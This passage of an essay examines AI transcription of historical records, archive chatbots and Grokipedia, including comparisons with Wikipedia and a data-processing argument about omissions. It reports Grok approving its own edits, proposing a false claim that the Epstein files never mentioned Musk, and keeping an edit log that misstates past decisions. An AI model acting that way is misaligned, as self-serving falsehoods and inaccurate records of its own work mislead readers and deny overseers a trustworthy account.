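All three models made the other 33 errors in the same way, so comparing their transcriptions could not reveal them. About a third were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" for "Mooss". Five were small omissions and two were insertions. Humphries found none that changed the meaning. That is reassuring for English letters and accounts, but a prison register with notes squeezed into its margins is harder to transcribe.

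Someone therefore also needs to transcribe a random sample of pages without seeing the model's version, then count what the model left out. This takes the most labour, but it is the only way to learn the omission rate without relying on another model.

Everyone who entered the prison must have left it or died there, so an entry with no outcome is also worth rechecking. This would expose many missing deaths, but not a missing second offence, because the entry looks complete without one. Account books allow a stricter check. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), Humphries had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra correct an 8,002-row transcription of a daybook against 353 page images. The model tested whether quantities, prices and totals agreed, and if a line was missing from a bill, the remaining items would usually not have added up to the total.

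### Accuracy on historical handwriting

Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, announced in November 2025 that Gemini 3 had solved handwriting recognition. Its character error rate on his English documents was 1.67 per cent, counting capitals and punctuation. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, dispute that the problem is solved. They tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages, 63 per cent of them handwritten. These are the character error rates of the two systems that did best overall:

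| Pages | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| English manuscripts from a public transcription project | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| French personal writings, 1914–18 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Medieval Latin books of hours | 7.4% | 11.7% |
| Spanish pages, various | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th centuries | 49.7% | 27.8% |
| All handwritten pages | 28.5% | 31.2% |

Most of these sets contain only ten or twenty images. The score also penalises a model that transcribes columns in a different order from the reference, even if every word is right. Each general-purpose model got one short instruction, and newer models have come out since. Still, the differences between rows are large enough to show that a result for English letters is a poor guide to results for other archives. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the Havana logbooks, and Sanjurjo warns that the models' biases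 on Spanish colonial records are largely unmeasured.

Specialised training still helps with the hardest material. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that no ready-made model produced a useful transcription of medieval court rolls. A model trained for the purpose got 18 per cent of words wrong. Corrections by Gemini 3 Pro cut that to 12 per cent, but made the transcription of one roll worse.

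Models also still invent text. In *Impact of Iterative Fine-Tuning on Transcription Accuracy in Complex Historical Sanskrit Manuscripts* (2026), a model called Sarvam Vision produced long runs of random characters, and its average error rate on one manuscript reached 144 per cent. Errors of this kind make a page useless, but they are easy to spot.

### Why many historians welcome the tools

The alternative to an imperfect transcription is often no transcription. Candela estimates in *Recovering Hidden Histories* that one trained researcher would need 15 to 20 years of full-time work to transcribe the records of slavery and forced labour in colonial Paraguay. Historians can in principle consult a register that isn't searchable, but few will find the person they are looking for in it.

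Historians at the University of Southampton used AI to transcribe port books that English customs officers kept from 1565. Centrum.cz's *AI přečetla 100 000 stran rukopisů z 16. století* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 pages yielded 43 million words and over a million records of voyages, ships and cargoes. The records show that Europe accounted for about 80 per cent of the recorded value of England's overseas trade in 1696–97, despite the growth of the colonies. The transcriptions are more than 90 per cent accurate, and the database marks the records that AI produced.

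Whether 90 per cent is good enough depends on the question. A historian can trace a ship that made fifty voyages even if the model misread its name five times. But a prisoner in Havana may appear only once, and a search by surname will miss that prisoner if the model misread it.

Supporters also argue that searchable records make new kinds of research possible. At Notre-Dame in Paris, a team trained AI to transcribe 14,600 pages of the medieval cathedral chapter's registers, with 88 to 94 per cent of characters correct. Julie Claustre, who leads the project, says in iDNES.cz's *Více než 200 let ho nikdo nerozluštil* that the work would have taken decades by hand and that researchers can now study questions they could not study before. The registers have already revealed details of the building's upkeep and the care of abandoned children.

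Gilman, in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*, compares language models to JSTOR, the database of academic journals. In 1995 he planned to spend a year leafing through fifty years of journals for a dissertation on the idea of modernisation. Using JSTOR, he found within days that sociologists and political scientists had used the word far more than economists, so he changed his plan and spent the time he saved on wider reading. He accepts that he lost context by not reading the journals cover to cover. But he used JSTOR to find articles that he then read, and the comparison holds only for historians who use a model to find sources and then read them.

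Humphries's best example meets that condition, because an original document confirmed the model's hypothesis. He asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808, which he had been unable to work out for years. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* reports that the model named Louis de Rohan-Chabot, a French aristocrat serving as a British officer, and suggested that a microfilmed diary in Cleveland would settle the question. The diary's handwriting matched, and in it Chabot mentioned making sketches on the trip.

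Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, expects many such discoveries if historians work with the newest models. He thinks the best problems have fully digitised evidence and answers that can be clearly proved or disproved. Those criteria exclude much of history. Gilman himself expects that most letters, ledgers and photographs will never be digitised, which makes visits to archives more valuable. The Havana logbooks are available to a model only because Izaguirre went there and photographed them.

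### Assistants that answer from an archive

Once an archive has machine-readable text, it can add an assistant that answers questions from its documents. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, Finola Finn and Donal Khosrowi argue that these tools blur distinctions that historical work depends on. A record of a parliamentary debate is a source, a catalogue entry that leads a reader to it is part of a finding aid, and a paragraph about why the debate mattered is an interpretation. Readers used to get these from different places and could easily tell them apart, but an assistant delivers them in one reply, with the references attached to fluent prose.

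The way archives present the tools adds to the confusion. The European Parliament's site invites people to chat directly with its documents, and one admirer wrote online that the history it offers is "not intermediated". But archivists chose what to keep and digitise, software selected a few documents, and a model worded the answer. In an example from Finn and Khosrowi, the assistant draws on at most ten documents for each question, selected from 75,000 checked files that make up 5 per cent of an archive of 1.5 million.

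They consider the objection that the public misunderstood archives long before chatbots. They reply that an assistant is more opaque and error-prone than a human expert, while its ease of use hides the work that an expert would have done. They don't want archives to abandon the tools, which can find related documents that share no keywords. They would like archives to separate searching from interpreting, state which files an answer draws on, and call the answer something like a "document synthesis".

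### A page image beside every answer

An assistant for the Havana logbooks might solve part of the problem by showing the page image beside every answer. Humphries's transcription program, ArchivePearl, has a similar layout, with the image next to the text and doubtful words marked on both. If the assistant replied that José died of fever, a reader could see whether the clerk had written "fever" or only "died". The reader might also spot a marginal note missing from the answer. Because the image would already be on the screen, readers would not need to follow links, which users of Google's AI Overviews seldom do.

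Many members of the public can't read a nineteenth-century Spanish clerk's handwriting, so for them the image would mainly be something to show a specialist. It would still be better than a bare reference, because the specialist could settle the point in a minute.

The design is much less useful when the assistant serves as a finding aid. If the assistant answers that no prisoner died of fever in 1850, it has no page to show. Because it searches the transcriptions, if the model dropped the line about a death, any search for that death will miss the page, and the reader won't be shown its image. A single image also can't support a claim about how harshly the prison treated enslaved people, because such a claim depends on thousands of entries and on how someone chose to compare them.

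To answer the question about fever honestly, the assistant would report how many pages it had searched, how many had not yet been transcribed, and what share of deaths the model had missed in a sample checked by hand. It would also let the reader leaf through the 1850 volume in its original order. Someone would still have to transcribe the sample, but these additions are cheap compared with the photography, and they would meet much of Finn and Khosrowi's objection.

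## Grokipedia as a record meant for descendants

The Havana team keeps a photograph of every page beside the model's text so that later historians can correct the text. Elon Musk wants to preserve a model's text for much longer. In 2025 he wrote that copies of Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that his company's model Grok writes, would go into orbit, to the Moon and to Mars. He mentioned copies of the encyclopedia but not of its sources. If those copies outlasted everything else, descendants would have a model's account instead of the historical record.

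### How Grok writes and corrects articles

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete". By August 2026 the site had more than 6 million articles (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). English Wikipedia had about 7.1 million in January.

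Readers can change an article only by submitting a suggestion through a form, which Grok approves or rejects. In the first few months, a decision typically took about three minutes. Grok also submits suggestions to itself. By February 2026 these made up more than three-quarters of the total, and Grok approved about two-thirds of them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). On 31 January, Grok proposed adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

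Each article has a public log of suggestions, but the log is unreliable. Grok seems to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March, and many older suggestions then changed from "approved" to "rejected" because the passages they referred to no longer existed. An outside copy of the log shows that in launch week Grok approved ten suggestions about the actress Prunella Scales. The site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article appears to include them.

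After 24 April the articles apparently stopped changing, and updates resumed only in late September. DiResta and Robertson confirmed the freeze by comparing about 480 pages that the Wayback Machine had copied both before and after that date, none of which had changed. Anyone who wants to know how Grokipedia developed therefore already depends on copies that other people made.

### What comparisons with Wikipedia found

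At launch, 56 per cent of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that some articles without the notice were copies too. Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station contained the mistake "Commissioned on 1996", and so did Grokipedia's, which gave Wikipedia no credit. As with medieval scribes, the shared mistake points to copying. (Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, but did this study independently.)

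Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026) tracked 1,387 Grokipedia articles about American and German cities in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*. In October 2025, 174 of them carried notices crediting Wikipedia, but by 8 December none did. The content of those articles had also changed markedly, which suggests that Grok had rewritten them. It is now hard to tell how much of their content still derives from Wikipedia.

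Grokipedia's sources were weaker on average. Sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable received 12.7 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7 per cent of Grokipedia's. Of the Grokipedia articles without the notice, 11.7 per cent cited at least one site that Wikipedia blacklists, compared with 0.9 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's own ratings favour Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result with reliability scores from outside researchers.

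Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the subjects Wikipedia's volunteers edit most in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* About two-thirds of the Grokipedia versions differed sharply from Wikipedia's, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable and cite fewer sources*. Those versions cited more right-leaning news media, mainly in articles on history and religion and on literature and art. Heavily edited pages tend to cover contentious subjects, so the shift is probably smaller across the whole site. Grokipedia had 20 references per thousand words and Wikipedia 35, but Grokipedia's articles were so much longer that they cited about twice as many sources in total.

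The developer's values may influence an encyclopedia as they do a chatbot. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four models, including Grok, to rate the neutrality of both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians. The models rated 39 per cent of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 30 per cent of Wikipedia's. These percentages are unreliable, because Claude rated only 25 per cent of all the articles as neutral and DeepSeek rated 87 per cent as neutral. But every model, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia was more favourable to social liberals.

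Individual articles can be badly wrong. Grokipedia has two articles about Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One merges him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002, giving him 19 years in the minor leagues. He counted 32 errors in the other, only seven of which Grok seemed to have made up. His Wikipedia article has no errors and is an eighth as long, but he says it dwells on trivial events and includes no criticism of his work. He thinks Grokipedia shows that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web.

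Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, traced several mistakes in an early *Grokipedia* article to bad sources and complained that Grok did not question a source even when another contradicted it. xAI released a new version on 30 September 2026, after all the large comparisons had been made, but Adair was still finding these faults in November.

### Copies for the Moon and Mars

In October 2025, Musk announced a plan to place copies of Grokipedia "etched in a stable oxide in orbit, the Moon and Mars", TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Takes On Wikipedia With AI-Powered Grokipedia Launch* reports. In November he said he would rename it Encyclopedia Galactica once it was good enough. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which scholars compile an encyclopedia to preserve knowledge as a galactic empire collapses. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia surges to 5.6M articles, almost 79%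 of English Wikipedia* quotes the line "This time, it will not be lost" from a later post about copies in stone.

No copy of Grokipedia seems to have left Earth. Musk said that it had a "long way to go", and by August 2026 he had not posted about it since February. Sending a copy into space is feasible, though, and Musk also runs SpaceX, which could supply the rockets. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carried a small library, including English Wikipedia and many books, to the Moon on thin nickel discs. It crashed, and nobody knows what condition the discs are in.

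Musk compared Grokipedia to the Library of Alexandria. The library held scrolls of the works themselves, whereas he described Grokipedia as a "distillation of all knowledge". Later readers would have learned from an encyclopedia about the scrolls that Sappho wrote poems, and perhaps what they were about, but it would have left out most of the poems.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any distillation can pass on. Call the events of the past *E*, the surviving record *R*, and an article based on that record *A*. As before, mutual information, *I*, measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the article's writer knows about the events only through the record, then

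$$I(E;A) \le I(E;R)$$

In words, the article can't contain more information about the past than the record did. This is the data-processing inequality.

The proof is short. Suppose someone reads the record first and the article second. The record supplies *I*(*E*;*R*), and the article adds nothing, because everything in it about the events came from the record. Now suppose the same person reads the article first. It supplies *I*(*E*;*A*), and the record then supplies whatever the article left out, written *I*(*E*;*R*|*A*). The order of reading cannot change the total, so

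$$I(E;R) = I(E;A) + I(E;R \mid A)$$

The last term is never negative, which gives the inequality. This term also measures how much descendants would lose if they had only the article.

The inequality applies to a brilliant historian as much as to Grok. Better reasoning can reach conclusions nobody had noticed, but only if the record already supported them. For the same reason, *R* has to include everything the writer used. Grok's article on a battle may contain more than any single book about it, because Grok also draws on other books and web pages.

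A derived account can still be much more useful than the record, since few people could make sense of a warehouse of unsorted files. It can even keep everything the record shows about a particular question, as "Thirty-one people were buried that week" does for the number of burials in a parish register. But the writer has to choose what to keep without knowing what later readers will ask.

### A massacre that may never have happened

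Suppose an army occupied 1,000 towns and committed massacres in 100 of them, and the record shows which. A model writes an article about every town. The articles mention 60 of the massacres, omit the other 40 and invent none. Centuries later, a descendant's only information about one of the towns is its article, which mentions no massacre.

There are 940 articles without a massacre. Nine hundred are about towns where none happened, and 40 are about towns where the model left it out. The chance that this town had one is therefore

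$$\frac{40}{900 + 40} \approx 4.3\%$$

The descendant can do this calculation only if they know how often the model omitted massacres, which they can't learn from the article because it would read the same at any rate of omission. The chance would be 0.6 per cent if the model had omitted 5 of the 100, and 9.1 per cent if it had omitted 90.

A reader who knows only that one town in ten had a massacre lacks 0.47 bits of information about whether any given town had one. The record supplies all of it. An article supplies 0.23 bits on average, so the model kept only about half of the information, although it mentioned 60 per cent of the massacres.

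Articles by other models would help if the models' omissions were independent. The table gives the chance that a massacre happened when none of the articles mentions one, assuming each model omits 40 massacres.

| What the descendant has | Chance of a massacre |
|---|---|
| One article | 4.3% |
| Three articles, with independent omissions | 0.7% |
| Three articles, with half the omissions shared | 2.3% |
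| A thousand articles, with half the omissions shared | 2.2% |

In the last two rows, every model omits the same 20 massacres, perhaps because hardly any web page mentioned them. Each model also omits a quarter of the other 80 at random. Comparing more models soon reveals the random omissions but never the shared ones. Real models learn from much of the same text, and some now draw on one another's output. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Storing copies of the same article on three worlds would protect it from accidents but leave the chance at 4.3 per cent.

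An original source can do something that no number of these articles can. Suppose the descendant also finds the town's burial register. Burials jumped in 36 of the 40 towns whose massacres the model omitted, and disease caused a similar jump in 45 of the 900 other towns. If this register shows a jump, the chance of a massacre rises from 4.3 per cent to

$$\frac{36}{36 + 45} \approx 44\%$$

More articles without a massacre could only have lowered it. The names and ages in the register might then settle the question, because an epidemic rarely kills forty young men in a day and spares everyone else.

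### An undocumented selection

The developer could also give descendants the omission rate they lack. Historians could measure it on a random sample while the sources still exist, as they could for the Havana transcriptions, and someone could etch the results in a few lines beside the text. The descendant in the example could then work out the 4.3 per cent.

In 2025 critics objected to AI as an "artificial historian" for the similar reason that nobody documents how it selects its material. Human historians also select, and many do it badly, but they name the archives they used, so a colleague can go there and check what they passed over. A Grokipedia article lists the pages it cites but not the pages that Grok retrieved and ignored. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) points out that traditional theories of knowledge assume an identifiable person who can give reasons for a claim. Wikipedia's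 authors are often anonymous, but its public edit histories and discussion pages preserve many of their reasons, including the losing arguments.

An opinion piece in Salon argues that AI gives the most weight to whatever privileged institutions preserved in the greatest numbers. The evidence on memorised books broadly supports this, because Llama memorised far more of the texts that exist in many copies. In the example, omissions would then be most common in poor and remote towns, so a single omission rate for all 1,000 would be misleading. The piece goes too far when it calls AI inherently incapable of producing an accurate image of the past. A model can transcribe a register accurately, and people can check the transcription against the register while it survives.

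### Whether history is dying

In "The Death of History" (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson and the AI researcher John-Clark Levin argue that AI and social media are overwhelming the institutions and methods that have preserved historical truth for decades. Ferguson, who wanted his career to teach people how antisemitic talk can lead to genocide, concluded that he had "failed utterly". The Free Press then asked other historians and writers, including the Holocaust historian Deborah Lipstadt, whether history was really dying.

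Victor Davis Hanson, a historian of ancient Greece and of war, saw the same danger but did not accept defeat. He compared modern technology to a pump that delivers a thousand times as much water as an old hand pump, though the water is the same. He blamed historians for staying out of online arguments and wanted them to answer false history with podcasts, online courses and new technology.

Hanson is right that historians can use the same tools as the people they are trying to correct. His comparison to a pump fits a model's account less well, because a pump doesn't change the water, while a model rewords its sources and drops some of their facts. His remedy also requires evidence. Historians can refute Holocaust deniers because the German orders, the camp records and the survivors' testimony exist. Descendants with only an encyclopedia could argue just as energetically but would have no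 evidence to settle the argument. Ferguson and Levin mainly fear what people will believe while the evidence still exists, and those beliefs can be corrected.

### Livy and his summaries

Every earlier generation also inherited a selective record, and historians have learned a great deal from summaries. Livy wrote a history of Rome in 142 books, of which 35 survive. For nearly all the others, historians have only the *Periochae*, short ancient summaries by an unknown writer, and some quotations in later authors. They rely on these summaries for parts of Roman history because there is often no better source. If everything else disappeared, historians would be just as grateful for Grokipedia, which covers many more places and people than Livy did.

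But historians can judge the *Periochae* because other evidence survives. They can compare the summaries of the 35 surviving books with Livy's full text to see what the writer tended to leave out, and how often. A papyrus from Egypt preserves part of a second summary that covers some of the same books. Livy himself worked from earlier accounts that are mostly lost, but some of what he wrote can also be checked. For example, a bronze tablet preserves the Roman authorities' orders of 186 BC against the cult of Bacchus, an affair that Livy describes at length.

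Grokipedia would also be harder to check than the *Periochae*. Each of those summaries follows one book in order, so historians know roughly what it condensed. A Grokipedia article may combine fifty web pages with whatever Grok learned in training. A descendant reading the merged biography of Bill Adair might find it odd that a man managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 and later won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism, but could not be sure that the article was about two people.

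### Sending the sources too

The best reply to the whole worry is that nobody has to choose between the account and the sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 445 citations of Wikimedia's sites in Grokipedia and put them at about one in 100,000, which implies roughly 45 million citations at launch, or 50 per article. At that rate, 6 million articles would have about 300 million. If every cited page held 10 kilobytes of text, all of them would take

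$$300 \times 10^6 \times 10 \text{ kilobytes} = 3 \text{ terabytes}$$

An ordinary hard drive holds that much, and the real total would be smaller because many citations point to the same page. Photographs and video would need far more room. Hard drives fail within decades, but Microsoft has stored several terabytes on a glass plate about the size of a drinks coaster. Glass is mostly silicon dioxide, so it may be the kind of "stable oxide" Musk has in mind.

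Permission to copy the sources would be harder to get than space to store them, because publishers own many of the cited pages and some already refuse to let the Internet Archive copy their work. The collection would also leave out every archive that nobody has digitised. Even so, a random sample of complete sources would let descendants estimate how much Grok leaves out, as the surviving books of Livy let historians do for the *Periochae*. Grok's poor choice of sources would also matter less, since even a Stormfront page that is bad evidence about the people it attacks is a primary source on what neo-Nazis wrote.

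Grokipedia could then help people read the rest. Descendants may not know English. A very long text about stars, animals and arithmetic would be a good place to start learning it, because they could compare the text with things they already understood.
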